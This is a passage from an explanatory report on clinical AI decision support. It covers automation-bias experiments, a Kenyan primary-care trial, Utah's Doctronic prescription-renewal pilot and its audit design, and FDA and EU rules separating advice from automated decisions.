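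*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. With each image, the researchers showed a suggested rating that they falsely said came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

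| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some of those images may have been hard anyway, and the experiment does not show how the same radiologists would have rated them without AI.

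Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who had a language model and the usual reference sources with physicians who had only the usual sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores for the 50 participants as 76% with the model and 74% without, not a significant difference. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access to the model either did not get its best answers or did not act on them.

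These results are compatible, because people can rely too much on an answer that is already in front of them and still get too little from one they have to look for. The radiologists saw a finished rating beside every image, from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. The physicians in the diagnostic experiment had to get answers from a general tool themselves.

### Drafts that are ready to send

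Software that drafts replies to patients' messages gives clinicians a finished answer that is especially easy to accept. A physician who accepts a sepsis recommendation still has to order the fluid, but one who accepts a draft only has to press send. Editing a sentence counts as adapting the draft, and writing a new reply counts as rejecting it.

Suppose a patient with heart failure, whose cardiologist has told her to limit fluids, writes that her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. The draft reply tells her to stand up slowly and drink more water, which is sensible advice for most people. A physician who doesn't remember the fluid limit or open her record would see nothing wrong with the draft. As with displayed reasons for a treatment, the omission is harder to spot than a false statement would be.

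When clinicians send a high share of drafts unedited, the drafts might be excellent, or the clinicians might not be reading them closely. A hospital can tell which only by checking what happened to the faulty drafts. It can have someone compare a sample of sent messages with the records, or plant errors in a simulation and count how many go uncorrected.

### The Kenyan trial

Most of these experiments used simulated patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial in Kenya that tested a recommendation system with real patients and measured their health as well as their clinicians' decisions. The results cover 9,691 patients who visited 16 Penda Health clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not physicians, see the patients at these clinics.

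The software, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinical officer examines the patient and types notes. GPT-4o compares the notes with national guidelines and flags concerns about the diagnosis or treatment. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), who evaluated an earlier version, describe it as a safety net that activates only when needed. The clinician forms a view first, as the chest pain clinicians did, but the comment arrives during the visit, when the clinician can still ask the patient another question.

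ReachMD reports a trial that randomised clinicians rather than patients. 52 clinical officers had the tool, and 51 used the same record system without it. This design makes sense because a clinician treating patients in both groups would probably apply what they learned from the alerts to patients in the comparison group.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to epocrates, it occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, not a significant difference. Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used AI found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate.

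The trial found better decisions but detected no improvement in outcomes. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little to improve. If the groups were about equal in size and patients' results were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 0.6 percentage points. The tool could therefore have prevented one in five treatment failures, or increased failures by somewhat more than a fifth, without the trial detecting it. The true margin is wider because patients who share a clinician tend to have similar results.

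Two weeks is also a short follow-up period. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri, who credits the tool with prompting her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. If the illness was progressing slowly, missing it might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and the tool may sometimes have prompted unnecessary referrals.

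The trial is good evidence that the software changed what clinicians did, because random assignment decided who had it. The chest pain clinics could not show this with their 86% rate of use. The trial does not settle whether patients are healthier as a result. Several of Penda's own staff are among the trial's authors, as they were for the earlier evaluation, which they wrote with OpenAI employees. The finding on patients' health was hardly what either organisation would have hoped for, which is some reassurance about the reporting.

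### How much the clinician adds

A hospital that keeps a clinician in charge of every decision would like to know how much more accurate the decisions are as a result. The answer depends on how often the advice is right, and on what the clinician does in each case. Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Then

final accuracy = a × P(correct | advice right) + (1 − a) × P(correct | advice wrong)

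where P(correct | advice right) is the probability that the final decision is correct when the advice was right, and P(correct | advice wrong) is the same probability when it was wrong.

Suppose the advice is right in 90% of cases. Clinicians end up with the correct decision 98% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Their final accuracy is

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 20% = 88.2% + 2% = 90.2%

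Software acting alone would be right in 90% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the clinicians correct 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations but replace 18 of the 900 right ones with wrong decisions, so their reviews produce a net gain of two correct decisions.

With the same two habits, the clinicians' contribution changes with the quality of the software.

| Advice right | Final accuracy with clinicians | Clinicians' contribution |
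|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.8% | +6.8 points |
| 80% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| 90% | 90.2% | +0.2 points |
| 95% | 94.1% | −0.9 points |
| 99% | 97.2% | −1.8 points |

The clinicians' contribution reaches zero when the software is right about 91% of the time. Above that, clinicians who behave this way make decisions worse on average, because there are few errors left to catch and many correct recommendations they could wrongly reject. Their behavior would probably change in practice. They might reject less advice from a system that is nearly always right, and they might also stop noticing when it is wrong.

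The 98% and 20% figures are invented, but the experiments include real ones. In the mammogram study, the advice was right for 28 of the last 40 images (70%).

| Decisions | Advice right | Correct when advice right | Correct when advice wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, little experience | 70% | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Mammograms, moderate experience | 70% | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
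| Mammograms, very experienced | 70% | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Injured children, recommendation shown in time | 74% | 65% | 51% | 61% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by copying the software, and only by about a point. The trauma clinicians would have gained 13 points by copying it. It would be unfair to conclude that they should have followed its advice, because the researchers had set the software's accuracy themselves and nobody had told the clinicians what it was. But their losses came mostly from not taking good advice, which discussions of automation bias tend to overlook.

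The sepsis physicians are the encouraging exception. The single recommendation was optimal in about 32% of their decisions, and they chose an optimal treatment in 56.3%. Even if they had followed every optimal recommendation, they must have found an optimal treatment in at least 36% of the decisions in which the recommendation was not optimal. That figure includes any decisions in which they adapted the recommendation, because the formula depends only on whether the final decision was correct.

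The physician writing in the Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies covering a wider range of tasks. In those studies, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

A hospital cannot make clinicians contribute more to accuracy simply by telling them to be more suspicious. When the advice is right nine times in ten, each point of accuracy lost on good advice lowers overall accuracy by 0.9 points, while each point gained on bad advice raises it by only 0.1. If clinicians corrected 50% of wrong recommendations instead of 20%, but kept only 94% of the right ones, overall accuracy would be 89.6%, slightly below the software's 90% alone. If they corrected 50% and still kept 98%, it would be 93.2%.

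Clinicians have to be able to tell good advice from bad, which requires information the software lacks, such as findings from examining the patient, an old scan that never reached the data, or knowledge of the kinds of case in which the software tends to fail. They also need the time and opportunity to use this information before the decision is settled. A clinician who looks only at the data the software has already analysed, and who is worse at analysing them, has little to add.

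Clinicians can also add more by concentrating on the cases where the software is likely to be wrong. Suppose the software flags 200 of the 1,000 cases as difficult, as the sepsis system might do by counting plausible treatments, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. Clinicians review only those 200. With more time for each, they keep 95% of the right recommendations and correct half of the wrong ones, making 163 correct decisions. The software is right in 760 of the other 800 cases, so the total is 923, compared with 902 when clinicians reviewed everything. However, 40 patients receive a wrong treatment that no clinician looked at, and a quick review of every case would have caught perhaps eight of those errors.

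Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some medical mistakes do far more harm than others. The 18 good recommendations that clinicians wrongly change may be cases where another treatment was nearly as good, as it often is in sepsis. If the 20 errors they catch include a tenfold overdose, the reviews are worth far more than two extra correct decisions in a thousand. If they catch only trivial errors and approve the overdose, the reviews are worth less. To judge what the reviews are worth, a hospital has to record the number and severity of the errors that clinicians catch and miss.

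## How automated clinical decisions are limited and supervised

When software acts without a clinician approving each case, people have to supervise it before and after its decisions, which is called system-level oversight. Beforehand, they decide which tasks and patients it may handle, what it may never do, and which cases it must pass to a clinician. Afterwards, they read its logs, audit some of its decisions, collect reports of harm and, if necessary, suspend it. How well these controls replace a clinician's approval depends on which mistakes they can catch.

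### Limits set in advance

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina before the patient notices any change in vision, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the screening in 12 months. It does not choose treatment. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary specialist appointment. If the software misses disease, the next year's screening may find it, though the damage may have progressed by then.

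The UpDoc insulin system makes a riskier decision, because too much insulin can make a patient's blood sugar dangerously low within hours. Besides keeping within the clinicians' limits, the software can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to the Hindustan Times. Patients who measure their blood sugar can also see the effects of a bad dose quickly.

A hard limit applies whatever the software calculates. If a clinician caps a patient's dose at 40 units, the software can't recommend 60. Referral rules are often weaker, because many depend on the software detecting that a case is unusual. If the software is wrong but nothing in the data looks unusual, it won't refer the patient.

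### How Doctronic renews prescriptions

Utah is testing a recommendation system that it and the telehealth company Doctronic intend to turn into an automated decision-maker. The AI renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called this the country's first state-approved program to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

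The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025, for 12 months with one possible extension of up to 12 more. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account, proves their identity, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
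2. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks the name. It then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that supplies records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. The software asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
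4. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI. A pharmacist with concerns can send it to a Doctronic physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The software may not start a drug, change a dose, renew controlled substances, or renew anything outside a list of about 190 drugs. After a limited number of refills, the patient has to see a clinician. The company must log every decision point so that reviewers can trace what happened.

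The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The software would become an automated decision-maker in phase two, because the pharmacy could then dispense the drug before any physician reviews the case. Physicians would still read every decision, but they could only limit the harm from a bad one. A patient with a 90-day supply has taken perhaps one or two pills if a physician reads the decision the next day, and a third of the supply if the physician reads it after a month. The agreement sets no deadline for this review, but state officials have since written that it must happen "soon after" the software issues the prescription.

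Press and legal accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both report that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement counts the first 250 patients in total. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so their version would require more than 2,000 reviews before the software acted alone. The agreement's version averages little more than one patient per drug, although some patients renew several. The software could therefore start renewing a drug by itself before any physician had checked how it handled that drug.

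Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to check every case in that phase.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of phase one. The table scales the percentages to 1,000 requests, though the real sample was small.

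| What the software did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 (72%) | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information |
| Referred the case | 280 (28%) | 193 (69%) | 87 found the referral overly cautious |

The physicians agreed with the software on about 85% of all requests. Among the disagreements, the 65 renewals are more important than the referrals, because an unsafe renewal can injure someone, while an unnecessary referral wastes time.

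A second physician reviewed those 65 and found about two thirds of them acceptable, which is how the state calculated that at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Giving a second review only to renewals that the first physician did not approve can only raise the approval rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, they would probably have questioned some of those too. The share that two physicians would both approve is therefore at most 91%.

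Even at 97%, about 22 of every 1,000 requests are renewals that neither physician would approve without more information. Many of these may have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

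The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. A bigger weakness is what they were looking at.

 

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. The 91% figure therefore measures how well the software drew conclusions from its own interview, but is little help in judging the interview itself. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, said in a meeting that the AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it gets, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. If a patient on a blood pressure drug doesn't mention having fainted last week, the software and the reviewer may both approve the renewal.

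Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where the software was too cautious. That would spare some patients a needless referral, but the software might also approve some renewals that it now stops. The results from the first patients would then come from an older version. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of a related problem she calls scope creep, in which a vendor may be able to change a system substantially after it is in use, with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start.

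### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejected the idea that renewals are administrative work.

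The next day, the state refused to halt the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that physicians had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic had to report every month, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. The department also told KUER, in *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, that the law did not require it to consult the board.

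This is a reasonable answer to the charge that patients were in danger during phase one, but not to the objection about phases two and three, when the reviews the state relied on would come too late to stop a renewal or would not happen at all. The officials did write that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to phase two. But the agreement sets no minimum values for its benchmarks, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, so the company and the state could disagree about whether Doctronic had met that requirement.

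Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, also doubts that the pilot will produce reliable data. He wants the state to suspend and redesign it.

The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but the state set up a joint working group with it, according to Fierce Healthcare, and dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026, physicians still had to approve every renewal that Doctronic's software recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so the software was still a recommendation system.

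### Pharmacy records and medical records

Some of the board's concerns were about information the software does not receive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, compares Surescripts with a full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, while a medical record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that a hospital doctor stopped the drug.

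Flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, can cause fatal rhythms in people who have had a heart attack. If a patient had a heart attack last month, the pharmacy record may still show flecainide as a current prescription, and the software would have to learn about the heart attack from the patient. The office proposed removing flecainide from the list.

It also proposed stricter rules for several other drugs. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban would answer fixed questions about bleeding before every refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. They would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90, and then have a physician review twice a year. These rules are better than relying on the software to detect complicated cases, because they apply even when the software fails to detect one.

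The office decided not to require access to medical records. It preferred that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note why any decline. One of its arguments is that ordinary renewals are also often made with little information. Covering clinicians approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The comparison is fair, but the office concedes that a patient's history is most informative in long-term illness, and Doctronic serves patients with long-term illnesses.

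Its other arguments are weaker. It claims that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, and the same memorandum lists kidney tests as relevant to that drug. It also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal in phase one, but they no longer do so in phase two, when missing records would be more dangerous.

The office worried that a strict rule would exclude patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. Under the strict option, these patients could still have used the service after a free video appointment. The appointment wouldn't recover old test results, but a clinician could ask about them and order new ones.

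### What a clean audit can show

Suppose physicians review the first 250 patients and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up yet. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, we look for the rate p at which 250 patients in a row would be free of errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

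If physicians find no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. A quick approximation of this bound is 3 divided by the number of patients. If physicians also find no serious errors in the next 1,000 patients, the bound for all 1,250 falls to about 0.24%. In a service with 100,000 patients, 1.2% would be 1,200 serious errors and 0.24% would be 240.

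The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. They may miss some because they read the software's account of the patient. If they recognise only 40% of serious errors, the bounds are two and a half times as high.

| Patients reviewed without a serious error | Bound if reviewers catch every error | Bound if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.60% |

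Reviewing more cases in the same way doesn't help find errors that reviewers cannot see at all, such as those caused by a patient not mentioning a heart attack. Someone would have to interview some of the patients again or check their medical records.

The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely for every patient, but they may cluster in one drug or one kind of patient. Suppose that 2% of patients ask for a particular blood thinner. Among 1,250 patients, about 25 would ask for it, and finding no errors in that group would give an upper bound of 11% on the error rate for that drug. After the first 250 patients, there would be only about five, and the bound would be 45%. The overall figure of 0.24% could therefore be correct even if the software made a serious error for one in ten patients on that drug.

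Counting renewals instead of patients would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of Doctronic's patients come back for a second or third prescription. If the software handles one patient's kidney disease incorrectly, it may make the same mistake with each drug that patient renews.

### Sampling, incident reports and suspension

In phase three, physicians would read only 5% to 10% of renewals. Suppose the software makes one serious error in the 1,000 renewals it handles each month. A random 10% audit would have a 10% chance of including that error. Over a year, the audits would have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors, but on average they would miss about 11. Random audits can show that a system is getting worse, but they protect few of the patients affected by its errors.

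A hospital or regulator could make better use of the same number of reviews by checking more of the dangerous cases. If blood thinners make up 2% of renewals, reviewing all of them would take 20 reviews a month. The remaining reviews could be of randomly chosen renewals, which could still reveal unexpected problems.

Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation for signs of error. The model can review far more cases than physicians could, but it may overlook the same things as the first system, and it can't find out what the patient didn't mention. The pharmacist is a more independent check, at least where the pharmacist knows the patient.

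The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". These reports are meant to reveal harm that audits miss, but a patient who bleeds after a bad renewal will probably go to an emergency department, where the staff may never learn that software renewed the prescription. The absence of reported incidents in the first months is therefore weak evidence of safety. The agreement provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but only in phase three.

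The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify how many errors would lead it to do so. The state could set a rule in advance. For example, it could accept up to 5 serious errors per 1,000 patients and suspend the software if reviewers find 10 or more during phase two. A system exactly at the acceptable limit would trigger this rule by chance about 3% of the time, while one with three times that error rate would trigger it about 93% of the time, provided the reviewers recognise the errors. A stricter threshold would protect more patients but would also stop more acceptable systems.

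Utah's newer pilots follow the same pattern with some changes. Nolla Health's software began prescribing acne treatments in October 2026. HealthDay reports that physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. If they find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. That rate would be alarming for blood thinners, but it is much easier to accept for the eight creams and gels in this pilot, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

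Nolla also met the licensing board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI's software screens patients for suicidal thoughts as well as drug interactions. The company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human review. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in third-party evaluators.

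### Removing the clinician where software does better

If software makes better decisions than clinicians, requiring a clinician's approval might make care worse. The Hindustan Times reports that in a 2026 study in Nature, an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

This comparison is between software alone and physicians alone. To decide whether to remove the physician, a hospital has to compare software alone with physicians who use it. The result depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, these figures would imply the following:

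| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 68.6% |
| Only the software right | 19.2% |
| Only the physician right | 9.5% |
| Both wrong | 2.7% |

In 28.7% of cases, either the software or the physician would be right, but not both. The software would be right in about two thirds of these. A physician who chose the right answer in more than two thirds of these cases would improve on the software's accuracy. A physician who did so in only 60% would lower overall accuracy to 85.8%, so patients would be better off without the review.

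Physicians' errors and MIRA's are unlikely to be independent, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. If physicians misdiagnosed every case that MIRA misdiagnosed, they could not correct any of its errors. The two accuracy scores are consistent with both independent errors and this complete overlap, so they can't show whether physicians should review the software's diagnoses.

The scores also come from simulated records, whose designers decide what each record contains and which diagnosis is correct. A real patient may forget a medicine, misunderstand a question or have two diseases at once, and the record may be out of date. Better diagnoses also may not make patients healthier. The Kenyan trial detected no improvement in patients' health.

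A better argument for removing the clinician is that some patients can't see one. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a hospital group in Utah, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW. For a patient who would otherwise go three weeks without blood pressure tablets, an automated renewal may be safer even if the software is somewhat worse than a careful physician. The state has not yet shown that Doctronic's patients are in this position. It reported no robust evidence of benefit on its status page, and some users might otherwise have got the same refill from their own doctor the next day.

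The argument is strongest for decisions that do little harm when wrong, are reversible, and have results that soon become visible. Prescribing acne cream meets these conditions fairly well. Renewing a blood thinner for 90 days does not, because the first sign of a mistake may be a serious bleed.

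## Where the law separates advice from automated decisions

Utah could waive its own rules to let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions, but it could not waive federal law, which classifies software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device unless an exemption applies. The most important exemption for clinical AI covers software that advises a professional. The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Its data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement, and its AI Act will require human oversight of most AI used as a medical device.

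### Four conditions for the US exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA clearance. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

1. **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
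2. **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendation:** its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. **Review:** its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

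The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is guidance and not binding law.

The input condition depends on the kind of data software analyses, so a simple tool can be a device while a more complicated one is exempt. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. Under the recommendation condition, software that advises patients instead of professionals is not exempt. A program that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take is therefore a device, even if it explains its calculations clearly.

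Whether software meets the review condition depends on what it discloses. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and tell the professional about missing data or other unknowns for the particular patient. The guidance describes two programs that rank treatments using the results of published clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program can be exempt because it gives the physician the full study reports, explains the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

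The two rankings could influence physicians equally, but they differ in what a physician can check. The experiments on explanations give reasons to doubt that physicians who can check a recommendation will do so, or that checking will expose its errors. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show whether they meet the condition. Such a test could measure whether physicians find and understand the information, but it would need a different design to measure whether physicians still follow wrong advice.

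Congress allowed the US health secretary to bring exempt software back under device regulation if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and allow a period for comment.

### Lists and single recommendations

Under the FDA's 2022 *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the previous version of the guidance, software that gave a list of options could meet the recommendation condition, even if it put them in order of priority. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment failed the condition because the FDA regarded such software as directing the professional. The agency argued that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. Software that produced a risk score for a specific disease also failed, because the FDA treated the score as a specific output.

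This was awkward for developers when a patient had only one reasonable treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the 2022 approach seemed to require a list of options in every case. A developer could comply by adding options no sensible physician would choose, which would have made the software look less directive without giving the physician more real choice.

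In 2026 the FDA kept its view that a specific output fails the recommendation condition. But it added that if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, it intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device rules against that software. Its examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that estimates the risk of future heart disease.

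Software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it as one. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device" software, but the text of the guidance does not support this. Gonzalez and Newberger read the guidance correctly in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), and note that the practical result for developers is the same, except that the FDA can withdraw its discretion.

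The FDA has already changed its position quickly. According to the National Law Review, the agency defended some of its 2022 positions in January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them, and loosened them a year later. It could tighten them again without any change in the statute.

Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The sepsis experts rated several treatments equally highly for some patients but not for others, so software that always showed one treatment would fit the policy for only some patients, even before considering urgency. The policy is also somewhat circular, because a physician may be using the software to find out whether only one treatment is appropriate.

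The distinction between lists and single answers also doesn't account for some of designers' influence. Of the three invented treatments described earlier, A has the best survival, but B and C are reasonable choices for some patients, so software that showed only A would fall outside the FDA's policy. Software that showed A and then B could meet the recommendation condition, although the list would still omit C for the patient for whom C was best. The developer would have to explain the ranking under the review condition, but the guidance does not require a list to include every reasonable treatment.

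The case for treating single recommendations more strictly than short lists was never strong. Cooley points out that the FDA cites only one article, a 2004 engineering paper, to support its concern about automation bias. In the sepsis experiment, physicians did no worse with a single recommendation than with a short list.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

Law firms disagreed about how the FDA had changed its treatment of automation bias and urgency. Arnold & Porter told clients in *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the agency had removed its discussion of automation bias and no longer automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions. Sheppard Mullin likewise concluded in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) that the FDA had walked back its position on both factors, widening the exemption. Cooley, however, reported that the FDA had moved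 the discussion of automation bias to the review condition, and Covington reported that it had moved the limit on urgent software there too.

The FDA moved the material to its explanation of the review condition, where it still warns of automation bias and argues that urgency makes the bias worse. It also states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the recommendation. Software must meet all four conditions to avoid being classed as a device, so software for these decisions remains a device. The new enforcement discretion doesn't cover it either, because that discretion is only for software that meets the other conditions.

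The FDA issued a correction on 29 January, after these law firms had all written, but it does not explain the disagreement. It only deleted a leftover reference to urgency from the discussion of the recommendation condition, and Gonzalez and Newberger had already quoted the relocated passage on 8 January.

Arnold & Porter and Sheppard Mullin are right on the narrower point that the FDA deleted the sentences in which it argued that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. Its remaining concern is mainly that physicians will have too little time to think, whatever the format of the advice.

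Under this reading, the sepsis software that ranks combinations of fluid and vasopressor would be a device however many plans it displayed, because a patient whose blood pressure is falling needs treatment soon. By contrast, the FDA's examples of potentially exempt products include software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. A physician using that software is expected to have time to consider its advice.

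It is unclear how much time is enough. The FDA regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, but may choose not to enforce its requirements for software that predicts such an event at some unspecified future time. It gives no cutoff between the two.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions in every sector, including medicine. Article 22 forbids decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

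On a literal reading, an organisation could escape Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer proposed. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

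The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22. The person could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not formally have decided anything, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

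Two consequences matter beyond banking. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that the duty to comply falls on the company that produces the score as well as the one that uses it.

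### From credit scores to treatment scores

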